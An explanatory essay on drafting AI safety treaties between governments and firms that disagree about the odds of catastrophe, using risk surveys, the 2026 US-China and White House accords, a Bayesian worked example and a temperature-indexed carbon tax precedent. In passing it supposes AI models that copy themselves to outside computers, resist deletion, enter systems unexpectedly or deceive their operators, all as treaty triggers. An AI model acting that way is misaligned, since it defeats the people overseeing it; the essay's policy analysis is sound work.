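# Designing AI Safety Agreements Between Parties That Disagree About the Risk

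## Why different risk estimates block AI safety agreements

In an AI safety agreement, states or companies agree to make sacrifices to lower the danger from advanced AI systems. Most proposals aim to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI systems more capable than the people who operate them. States, companies and scientists disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Some put the probability above one in two, and others put it near one in a thousand. A government that sees almost no danger has little reason to make sacrifices to avoid it.

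Here, an *optimist* is a state or firm that thinks catastrophe from advanced AI is improbable, and a *pessimist* is one that thinks the same catastrophe is highly probable. Neither term implies that the party is right. A *contribution* is a sacrifice that lowers the shared risk, such as admitting inspectors, paying for safeguards or delaying a training run (the long computation that produces a model).

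### A benefit that nobody can keep to itself

Lower risk is a shared good, like clean air. If one state postpones a dangerous training run, the chance of catastrophe falls for every state, and those that did nothing can't be excluded from the benefit. But the state that postponed the run bears the whole burden of the delay. Suppose five parties face the same danger equally. Each party that contributes bears the full burden of its contribution but gets only a fifth of the benefit, so a contribution can be well worth making for the group but not for any party acting alone.

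The usual result is *free-riding*, in which each party hopes to enjoy the lower risk while leaving the others to contribute. The temptation is stronger with AI than with clean air, because a party that slows down also loses ground to its rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that "the stakes are well-understood" at the company, but that people there are "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Although Coxon had just quit, his account fits the theory that a firm can believe in the danger and still not slow down alone.

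The standard remedy is reciprocity. Each party promises to contribute if the others do, inspectors check compliance, and any party that cheats loses the benefit of the others' restraint. Even this is hard to arrange. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

Reciprocity addresses the worry that others will cheat, but it doesn't give a party that thinks the risk is low much reason to want the agreement. If everyone complies, each party gets a lower chance of catastrophe. A party values this at the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in probability, and a party that already puts the probability at one in a thousand sees little room to reduce it. Even perfect inspection would only assure it that its rivals are keeping a promise it never much wanted. Such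 a party may still want rivals to slow down for commercial or military reasons, but it will then seek terms that restrict the rival more than itself, and the rival will do the same.

### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. It asked researchers how likely they thought "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" were (the English wording comes from the 2023 round, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. In what appears to be the same survey, a quarter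 of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, not just death. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to end in disaster, left that out when he summarised the result in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

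Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. To count as a catastrophe, an event had to kill more than 10% of the people alive at its start within five years. The median estimate was 10% if AI progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and 2% if progress is slow.

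Median estimates don't show how far apart individuals are. For an earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar split in November 2026, when it asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, while others called it low and the evidence for it very weak. Some thought that too little is known to make any estimate.

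Well-known scientists disagree just as widely in public. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. That month, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. TVW reports that his greatest fear is that a few actors will capture and centralise control of AI.

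Heads of government differ in tone on AI risk. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Donald Trump said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. He has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that when the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for their countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither leader offered a forecast, and it would be rash to conclude from summit remarks that one government is optimistic and the other pessimistic.

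Parties can reach a deal even when their risk estimates differ widely. A reader commenting under Hanania's essay argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, because in both cases it is sensible to cut the risk by orders of magnitude. The argument holds as long as each party's estimate is above its *break-even probability*, the probability of danger at which a contribution is just worth what the party gives up to make it. For a contribution that requires little sacrifice, this may be far below 1%, and then an optimist and a pessimist can both sign. A year's delay in a contest for military advantage requires a much larger sacrifice, so the break-even probability is higher. Disagreement becomes an obstacle when the optimist's estimate falls below the optimist's own break-even probability. A negotiator can check this using each party's own forecast, so the parties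 don't need to agree on one.

### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

The agreements of autumn 2026 consist almost entirely of measures that require little sacrifice. In September the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 and 26 September, both governments announced a further dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and placed the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing kept the term AI and wrote "in November 2026".

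Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the measures in the package, the alert line comes closest to a duty triggered by an event. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

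Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this point. Public accounts of the summit do not make clear whether officials also held the promised November exchange as a separate session. The rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

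So, on the public record, the two governments have an exchange of views, an alert line without published rules, and a spoken understanding about military decisions. None of these slows AI development in either country. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely could accept all three without changing its mind.

The same is largely true of the accord that Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is not legally binding, though the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

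CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the signatories and administration officials settled at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that second date the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The milestones include no delay to training or release. These contributions are real but small, and they serve purposes that an optimist shares. The controls are partly meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, and a company that thinks extinction far-fetched can still want to prevent a break-in for which it may be held responsible.

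### Four devices for agreeing without a shared estimate

Negotiators who want costlier contributions, and who cannot wait for the parties to agree on the odds, have four drafting devices to work with.

An *if-then obligation* is a duty that takes effect only when specified evidence appears. For instance, two states might promise to halt their largest training runs if inspectors find a model that can copy itself to outside computers and resist deletion. The event or measurement that activates the duty is the *trigger*. An agreement built this way is a *contingent contract*. Its terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out, so each party can sign based on its own forecast. A farmer and an insurer can likewise sign a hail insurance policy without agreeing on the odds of hail.

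Expiry and review limit how much a party that thinks the risk is low will lose if it is right and the restriction was unnecessary. A *sunset clause* ends an obligation on a set date unless the parties renew it. If the parties schedule a review, they also need a *default rule*, which determines whether the obligation lapses or continues if they cannot agree at the review. This choice matters because the side that prefers the default can get it by refusing to agree. A *relaxation condition* states what must happen for a restriction to loosen, such as three years of inspections without a serious incident.

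An agreement can set limits on things that inspectors can count or test, instead of relying on the disputed probability of catastrophe, which no instrument can measure. A *compute threshold* limits the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. A *capability threshold* limits what tests show a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Two governments with opposite views of the danger can still read the same test result.

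A *side payment* is money, technology, market access or another benefit that a party receives in return for its contribution. If a pessimist gains more from an optimist's restraint than the optimist loses, some side payment would leave both better off. The optimist then slows down in return for the payment, without having to change its opinion of the risk.

This approach relies mainly on if-then obligations, and the case for them depends on the claim that an optimist will accept a duty it expects never to bind it. The optimist expects to give up almost nothing by making the promise, while the pessimist sees it as real protection because it expects the trigger condition to be met. If this is right, the parties' disagreement makes a conditional deal easy to sign, even though it ruled out an unconditional one.

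A party that thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still expect a trigger to fire. For example, a government that expects AI to become extremely capable but harmless will expect AI to cross a capability threshold early. This government worries about a *false alarm*, where the trigger fires although there is no danger, while a more pessimistic one worries about a *missed warning*, where danger arrives without the trigger having fired in time. Making a trigger more sensitive usually reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms, and how a party views that tradeoff depends on the probability of catastrophe, which the parties had agreed to leave open. An optimistic party that signed because it expected never to have to act may also *renege*, refusing or weakening its obligation after the trigger fires. The disagreement about the probability of catastrophe could then become a dispute over the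 trigger's wording or whether it has really fired.

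## Checking whether a deal exists without a shared estimate

The example below shows how a negotiator can use each party's own forecast to check whether a deal exists. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the real danger from AI.

### Two parties and one safety measure

The world is either dangerous or safe, and neither party knows which. The optimist thinks there is a 2% chance that it is dangerous, and the pessimist thinks there is a 40% chance. In a dangerous world, each party loses 100 units of whatever it values unless both take a safety measure. A party that takes the measure gives up 10 units in either world, and in a safe world the measure achieves nothing.

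This set-up deliberately rules out free-riding, because the measure fails unless both parties take it. The only obstacle left is their disagreement about the risk.

Suppose that the parties consider an unconditional promise to take the measure now. Each multiplies the loss of 100 by its own probability of danger and subtracts the cost:

Optimist: 0.02 × 100 − 10 = −8

Pessimist: 0.40 × 100 − 10 = +30

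Both parties have a break-even probability of 10%, which is the cost divided by the loss (10 ÷ 100). The optimist refuses because its estimate is only 2%. The pessimist's estimate is 40%.

### Making the duty depend on a warning

Now the parties choose a test and promise to take the measure only if the test produces a warning. It produces a warning in 80% of dangerous worlds and a false alarm in 5% of safe ones.

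| Step | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger with a warning | 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 | 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Chance of any warning | 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065 | 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35 |
| Expected loss prevented | 0.016 × 100 = 1.6 | 0.32 × 100 = 32 |
| Expected cost | 0.065 × 10 = 0.65 | 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 |
| Expected gain from signing | 1.6 − 0.65 = +0.95 | 32 − 3.5 = +28.5 |

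The optimist now signs. It expects to pay for the measure only 6.5% of the time. It expects three out of four warnings to be false alarms, but it accepts them because acting on the fourth prevents a loss ten times as large as the measure's cost.

The pessimist expects 28.5 instead of 30, a loss of only 1.5. It loses 8 units of protection because the test misses a fifth of the dangers the pessimist fears (0.40 × 0.20 × 100), but it saves 6.5 units by skipping the measure when there is no warning (0.65 × 10). The optimist would not have signed the unconditional promise, so without this deal the pessimist would get nothing. If the test missed most dangers, the pessimist would give up far more and might do better to pay the optimist for an unconditional promise.

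### How a warning changes each estimate

A signature is worth little if the optimist will refuse to act when the warning comes. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the optimist should think at that point. It divides the chance of danger with a warning by the chance of any warning:

Optimist: 0.016 ÷ 0.065 = about 25%

Pessimist: 0.32 ÷ 0.35 = about 91%

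The optimist's estimate has risen from 2% to about 25%, which is above its break-even probability of 10%. It still thinks that the world is probably safe, and it still disagrees sharply with the pessimist, but it now wants to take the measure. On its own forecast the measure is worth 24.6 − 10, or 14.6 units. Multiplying that by the 6.5% chance of a warning gives the 0.95 that the optimist expected when it signed. So an optimist that gains by signing will also want to comply, provided that the cost stays at 10 and it revises its estimate as it said it would. (An optimist that thinks danger strictly impossible will never want to comply, because no evidence can raise an estimate of zero.)

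If the test gives no warning, the optimist's estimate falls to about 0.4% and the pessimist's to about 12%. The pessimist's estimate is above 10%, so it would still prefer to take the measure and has a reason to press for a more sensitive test.

### How good the warning has to be

Suppose the test produces false alarms in 30% of safe worlds instead of 5%. The optimist now puts the chance of a false alarm at 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.294 and the chance of any warning at 0.31. After a warning, its estimate of the risk is 0.016 ÷ 0.31, or about 5%, so it would not want to comply. It would also refuse to sign, because it expects to lose 1.5 units (1.6 − 3.1 = −1.5). There is therefore no deal, even though the pessimist would still expect to gain 27 units.

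Odds make it easier to see where the limit lies. The odds of danger are its probability divided by the probability of safety, so the optimist starts at 2 to 98. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after a warning = odds before × (warning rate in dangerous worlds ÷ warning rate in safe worlds)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *likelihood ratio*. It is 80 ÷ 5 = 16 for the first test and 80 ÷ 30 = 2.7 for the second. The optimist starts at odds of 2 to 98 and breaks even at 10 to 90, so a warning needs a likelihood ratio of at least 5.4 to bring it to break-even. A test that catches 80% of dangers reaches that ratio if its false-alarm rate is below about 15%.

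The same formula gives the lowest risk estimate at which a party can sign. For the conditional promise with the first test, it is about 0.7%, compared with 10% for the unconditional promise. So many parties that would refuse the unconditional promise can sign the conditional one, though not all of them. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. A party with that estimate and the costs in the example would need a test with a likelihood ratio of about 92, which means a false-alarm rate below 0.9%.

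The deal would also work if the parties agreed about the danger. Two parties that both put it at 2% would still reject the unconditional promise and sign the conditional one, each expecting to gain 0.95. They gain because the warning is informative, so they can skip the measure in most safe worlds. Parties that disagree about the danger can sign the conditional promise without resolving their disagreement, as long as the test is good enough for the more optimistic of them.

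### Both parties must read the warning alike

The calculation used the same test error rates for both parties, and its result depends on this. If the pessimist thinks the false-alarm rate is 5% and the optimist thinks it is 30%, the optimist will refuse to sign a deal based on a test the pessimist considers excellent. This could easily happen with a test for models that deceive their operators, if the optimist thinks such deception is common but harmless.

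The example assumes that the parties' beliefs are what Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, call *concordant*. People with concordant beliefs may differ about the state of the world but agree on how likely each signal is in each state. Milgrom and Stokey think such beliefs arise naturally in statistical problems, where people disagree about an unknown quantity but the test's behaviour is an objective matter. A medical test is like this, because doctors can check its results against thousands of patients whose condition they later established. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, since none has occurred. The 80% in the example would have to be a judgement, and the parties might judge it differently for the same reasons that they disagree about the danger.

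The parties can manage with slightly less agreement. When a signal is public, Milgrom and Stokey's result requires people to agree only on its likelihood ratios. An optimist that thought the test caught 40% of dangers and gave false alarms in 2.5% of safe worlds would still get a ratio of 16, and the same 25% probability of danger after a warning. It would still sign the deal, though it would expect warnings half as often and so value the deal about half as much.

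Vague warnings are more troublesome. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies people who receive a statement, such as the output of an opaque algorithm, without knowing how its source produced it. The paper shows that two people can start with the same estimate, accept the same statement as true, revise their beliefs consistently with an extended form of Bayes' rule, and still end up with different estimates. This can happen with a statement such as "scenario A is at least twice as likely as scenario B", but not with one such as "the chance of rain is between 60% and 70%". If a treaty's trigger were a panel's finding that danger had become "more likely than not to be serious", two governments could accept the finding in good faith and disagree about whether it called for action. A test with published error rates gives them less room to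 disagree.

### Contingent contracts in business

Business negotiators have long used contingent contracts. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, published by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who insists he can finish an extension in two months and a customer who doubts it. They can agree on a 5% bonus if he finishes on time and a 5% penalty if he is late. The builder expects to earn the bonus, and the customer expects to collect the penalty. Lawrence Susskind of MIT, whose advice the article draws on, says that such terms let the parties "live with" their differences.

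Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a numerical example of the gain. An athlete, Jessie, thinks her prospective team, the Sharks, has a 60% chance of winning the title, while the Sharks put it at 10%. By their own forecasts, each dollar of bonus promised for a title is worth 60 cents to Jessie and costs the Sharks 10 cents. Both sides prefer a contract with a large bonus to one without, and they seem to gain more the further apart their forecasts are.

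Lax and Sebenius (2006) trace the first systematic study of such differences to Sebenius's work from 1980 and 1984 and to their own book *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). According to Braeuninger and Koenig (2000), Sebenius's 1984 study of the financial terms for deep-sea mining in the Law of the Sea Convention considered differences in the parties' probability assessments and risk aversion.

Unlike the safety measure, Jessie's bonus only moves money from one side to the other, so both sides can expect to gain from it only because they disagree. If both put the chance of a title at 60%, a dollar of bonus would cost the Sharks what it was worth to Jessie. At most one of the two forecasts is right, and the side with the worse forecast will lose on average. The safety measure prevents a loss for both parties if the danger is real, so one party can gain without the other losing.

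Guhan Subramanian of Harvard warns in the same Program on Negotiation article that a customer who is wrongly sceptical of the builder's schedule may overpay through the bonus, so negotiators should consider what the other party knows before proposing such terms. This matters a great deal for AI because a company knows far more about its unreleased models than a government does. If the company accepts a trigger without objection, it may have seen internal results suggesting that the trigger will never be met.

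### What the other party's willingness reveals

Subramanian's advice has a mathematical counterpart in results about people who share a *prior*, the probability they would assign before seeing any evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current estimates are *common knowledge*, those estimates must be equal, even if they are based on quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

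His illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, which two people have each tossed once. One got heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two in three. The other got tails and puts it at one in three. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on one in two. If each has made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, one exchange may not be enough. They have to keep exchanging revised estimates, and Aumann's result implies that this continues until they agree.

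By this reasoning, two parties with the same prior could not still hold estimates of 2% and 40% after a full and trusting exchange. If two governments know each other's estimates and still disagree, perhaps they started from different priors, or each thinks the other reasons badly. Aumann took the second possibility seriously, noting that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Governments also keep secrets and distrust each other, so their exchange may fall far short of the one the theorem describes. Sharing test results before drafting a treaty might narrow the gap between their estimates, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will close.

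Milgrom and Stokey applied similar reasoning to trade. In their model, the parties start from a *Pareto-optimal* position, where no exchange could make one party better off without making another worse off. If the parties then receive private information, agree on how to interpret such information, and fully understand each other's reasoning, they will still not trade. The only remaining motive for trading is the hope of a favourable bet, and a partner's willingness to take the other side is evidence that the bet is not favourable.

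They illustrate this with two people who have seen different evidence and are considering an even bet, each believing that their own side has a two-in-three chance of winning. Naive bettors would both accept, but more careful ones would each ask what evidence would have led the other to refuse. This rules out one case after another, until the bet can take effect only where the true odds are even, and anyone even slightly averse to risk then declines it. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, model the conversation itself and also find that, for parties with a shared prior, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

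None of this rules out the safety agreement in the example. Doing nothing is not a Pareto-optimal starting point, because both parties would gain by signing the conditional promise if they shared an estimate of 2%. The optimist can take the pessimist's eagerness as a sign of greater danger, raise its own estimate, and find the deal more attractive. But the theorems apply to any term that only moves money, such as a fine the optimist pays the pessimist whenever a warning appears. They also give each party a reason to be suspicious of the details. An optimist that expects to gain only 0.95 may refuse if it suspects the pessimist chose the test already knowing the result.

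Parties with different priors have more room to bet. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, dropped the assumption of a shared prior and identified the patterns of belief under which new information still leads to no trade. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* examines zero-sum deals between people with different priors, and finds that trade follows the direction of their disagreement and not that of their private information. Even so, private information can make people hold back. In a model by Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, each person will bet on an event at one set of odds and against it at another, but there is a range of odds in between at which they will do neither. (The result requires signals that vary smoothly, and it fails if there are only a few possible signals.)

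One way to reduce the suspicion is to tie obligations to facts that can be checked when the time comes to act. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies negotiators whose private information becomes public or verifiable by the time they must carry out the agreement. It describes equilibria (bargaining patterns that neither side gains by departing from) in which the parties always reach agreement.

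Milgrom and Stokey also help to explain why an AI treaty would refer to warnings. In their model, risk-averse people with concordant beliefs have a use for bets on a signal only as imperfect substitutes for contracts about the underlying event, when they can't make those contracts. A contract that pays out after human extinction is worthless, so parties that want terms tied to the danger have to tie them to earlier evidence of it.

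### Treaty models with different or uncertain beliefs

Environmental economists have studied similar problems between countries. Horowitz and Quiggin's *Consensus And Disagreement On The Probability Of Global Warming* (1992) models countries that start with different estimates of how fast emissions warm the planet. The countries are equally confident in their estimates and see the same new data each year. They can keep an agreement on equal percentage cuts, which is easy to revise but wasteful, or switch to tradeable emission permits, which are cheaper but, by assumption, impossible to change later. The country with the median estimate decides how strict either policy will be.

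Horowitz and Quiggin then consider the case where the median country has no preference between switching now and waiting. Every country less worried than the median prefers to wait, and so do the most worried countries. Only those slightly more worried than the median want to switch at once. Horowitz and Quiggin call the countries that prefer to wait an "alliance of the extremes". Each extreme expects the median country to adopt its view once new data arrives, so it hopes for a better deal later.

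The same thing happens in the numerical example. The pessimist sees a 35% chance of a warning, so it expects the optimist's estimate to rise, on average, from 2% to about 9%. The optimist considers a warning unlikely and expects the pessimist's estimate to fall from 40% to about 17%. Each believes that evidence will prove it right, so both are willing to let their obligations depend on it. But this belief also gives both a reason to resist fixed long-term commitments, or to put off signing anything. Horowitz and Quiggin derive their result informally and call the assumption that permits can't be changed "somewhat ad hoc", so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

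Beliefs also affect which countries join. İriş, Im and Ko (2020), in *Subjective Beliefs in International Agreements*, find that pessimism can reduce members' effort but increase their number, and that optimism does the opposite. Their pessimists may contribute less, whereas the pessimist in the example wants to contribute more, so their labels do not carry over directly. A stable coalition can contain a mixture of types or only the relatively more optimistic type. Judged by objective probabilities, mistaken beliefs typically leave members worse off, though countries outside may be better off and total welfare may rise. Vosooghi, who models climate coalitions when nobody knows how quickly greenhouse gases decay, also concludes that policymakers' beliefs affect their decisions to join.

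These models leave open why the parties should sign before a warning appears. In the example, both would want the measure once they had seen the warning, so they could wait and negotiate then. But the danger may leave no time for a long negotiation, and bargaining may be harder once each side knows how much it has at stake. After a warning, the measure is worth about 81 units to the pessimist on its own forecast, but only about 15 to the optimist. The optimist could threaten to refuse unless the pessimist paid it.

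Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, provides some support for signing early. He models two countries that know what it costs to cut pollution but not how much each will benefit, and that begin with identical expectations. He measures the difficulty of agreement by the side payment needed to win over a reluctant country, which is larger on average if the countries wait until they know their benefits. If their costs are also equal, they need no side payment before they learn their benefits, but they may well need one afterwards, because one country may turn out to benefit much less than the other. The optimist and the pessimist begin with different expectations, so Kolstad's result applies to them only by analogy.

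Kolstad excluded contingent contracts from his model. He granted that allowing them, or side payments, would largely eliminate the bargaining problem, but wrote that "political realities make it unlikely that a contingent agreement will be pursued."

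## A precedent from climate policy: a carbon tax tied to measured warming

Two years after Kolstad judged contingent pollution agreements politically unlikely, Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph, proposed one for climate change. People who feared global warming wanted a high tax on carbon emissions, and people who doubted it wanted little or none. McKitrick suggested a tax that would start low and then rise or fall with the temperature. No government has adopted it, but the debate over it raised several problems that a contingent agreement on AI would also face.

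### The formula and the bargain

McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, tied the tax to the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the air up to about 15 kilometres above the tropics. According to climate models, greenhouse gases should warm this region sooner and faster than the surface, while other causes, such as a brighter sun, should not produce the same pattern. Two teams, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and at Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) in California, estimate its temperature from satellite data. The formula uses the mean of their two figures:

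tax per tonne in US dollars = 20 × three-year average of the temperature anomaly in °C

The *anomaly* is the difference from the average for 1979 to 1998. In May 2007 the three-year average was 0.18 °C according to UAH and 0.29 °C according to RSS. The mean is 0.235 °C, which gives a tax of $4.70. That was close to the median estimate of the damage done by a tonne of emissions in a 2005 survey by the economist Richard Tol. Governments would update the tax every year, use all the revenue to cut other taxes, and set no cap on emissions. (McKitrick's 2007 article applies the rate to a tonne of carbon, but the version that National Review quoted applies it to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the second version is almost four times as strict.)

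Each side could estimate the future tax from its own warming forecast. McKitrick took the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, to imply that the tropical troposphere would warm by 0.2 to 1.2 °C per decade. It had warmed by only about 0.08 °C in the decade before he wrote. The table projects the tax from $4.70 in 2007, assuming that each of these warming rates stays constant.

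| Warming per decade | Rise in tax per decade | Tax in early 2025 | Tax in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 °C (recent trend in 2007) | $1.60 | about $8 | about $20 |
| 0.2 °C (lowest forecast) | $4 | about $12 | about $42 |
| 1.2 °C (highest forecast) | $24 | about $47 | about $228 |

A sceptic would sign expecting the tax in the first row or a smaller one. Some solar scientists expected cooling, which would have taken the tax to zero within two decades. People alarmed about warming would sign expecting the taxes in the lower rows. McKitrick, himself a sceptic, wrote that the ideal policy was a carbon tax set at zero, and that he liked his formula partly because he thought it would lead there.

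A rough estimate puts the tax at about $10 in early 2025, assuming the tropics warmed at the global rate. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for March, 2025* (Spencer, 2025) gives that rate as 0.15 °C per decade since 1979, which would put the three-year average in the tropics about 0.52 °C above the 1979–1998 level. The same method gives about $5 for 2007, close to the real figure. With measured temperatures, the 2025 tax would probably have been higher, because global readings in early 2024 and March 2025 were well above the trend line. So the tax would have at least doubled, contrary to McKitrick's expectation, but it would probably still have been much nearer the lowest IPCC forecast than the highest.

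### Turning a temperature into a price

McKitrick (2011) later gave the idea a theoretical basis in *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities*. Economists call a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it an *externality*, and the standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm. Nobody can calculate that tax directly for greenhouse gases, because the damage follows the emissions after a lag of unknown length. McKitrick criticizes the existing solutions to this problem. Some models produce an ideal tax path only by assuming away the main uncertainties. Bayesian models allow governments to learn from the effects of their policies, but the learning takes discouragingly long. If governments treat the tax as insurance against catastrophe, the premium becomes impractically large.

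His alternative starts from a *state variable*, an observable quantity such as temperature that emissions affect and that can therefore help set the right tax. He derives a simple formula that converts this variable into an approximation of the ideal tax, and sets out assumptions under which it works. In his numerical examples, the resulting tax can follow ideal paths that are straight or curved. The tax is *state-contingent* because it depends on the observed variable, much as the terms of a contingent contract depend on later events.

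In the 2007 formula, the transformation is multiplication by 20. Satellites can measure how much the air has warmed, but somebody has to decide how many dollars of damage to assign to each degree. If the true damage per degree is ten times what the formula implies, the tax will always be a tenth of what it should be, however accurate the satellites are. McKitrick answered, in a debate on the energy blog MasterResource, that every climate policy puts a price on the damage, openly or not. That is true, but the formula still only removes the need to agree on how much warming to expect. The parties must agree on how harmful warming is before they can choose the multiplier.

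### Whether any schedule can satisfy both sides

Robert Murphy, an economist who debated the tax with McKitrick, thought no version of it could satisfy both sides. Murphy (2010) argued in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* that sceptics would accept only a low starting rate. Temperatures might then stay flat for two years by chance, so a person who feared catastrophe would insist that the tax rise by "a factor of 20 or something" at the first sign of warming. But if that warming were a natural fluctuation, the sceptic would face an enormous tax because of it. Murphy also described a mirror image of the proposal, a tax that starts at $100 a tonne and falls to the extent that temperatures lag behind the IPCC's forecasts, which a sceptic confident of his own forecast ought to like too.

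McKitrick replied that an average over one to three years would make the tax follow sustained trends instead of the weather. This helps, but the average still moves a good deal. A commenter on Climate Audit's *The T3 Tax* (2007) calculated that the tax would have fallen from $6.00 in April 2005 to $4.69 in May 2007, a drop of more than a fifth. A steeper schedule would make the swings larger.

Suppose a tonne of emissions does $100 of harm if the danger is real and none if it is not. The optimist from the numerical example, who puts the risk at 2%, wants a tax of $2, and the pessimist, at 40%, wants $40. After a warning from the better test in that example, they want about $25 and $91. Even the optimist's preferred tax then rises about twelvefold, so a steep schedule need not deter that party if the evidence is good. After a warning from the poorer test, the optimist wants only $5 and the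 pessimist $64. A year or two of temperature readings is probably more like the poorer test, so Murphy's objection is a serious one for climate policy.

Even so, a party can accept a schedule it thinks is wrong if it prefers the deal to what it would have without one. A pessimist who would otherwise get no tax gains from one that goes from $2 to $25. That may change if the pessimist has to give something up in return, as it would under McKitrick's plan. In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, a 2013 restatement of the plan with a starting rate of about $10, McKitrick insisted that the tax replace all other carbon regulation. People who valued those regulations would have had to trade them for a tax that might never rise.

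*Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (McKitrick and Lee, 2017) offers a more formal defence. In its voting model, a fixed tax loses support as opinions about future warming spread further apart, but a state-contingent tax wins a majority however far apart those opinions are. The result holds to some extent even when voters misrepresent their beliefs. It doesn't show that two governments could agree, because a majority can pass a tax within one country, but a treaty between two states needs the consent of both.

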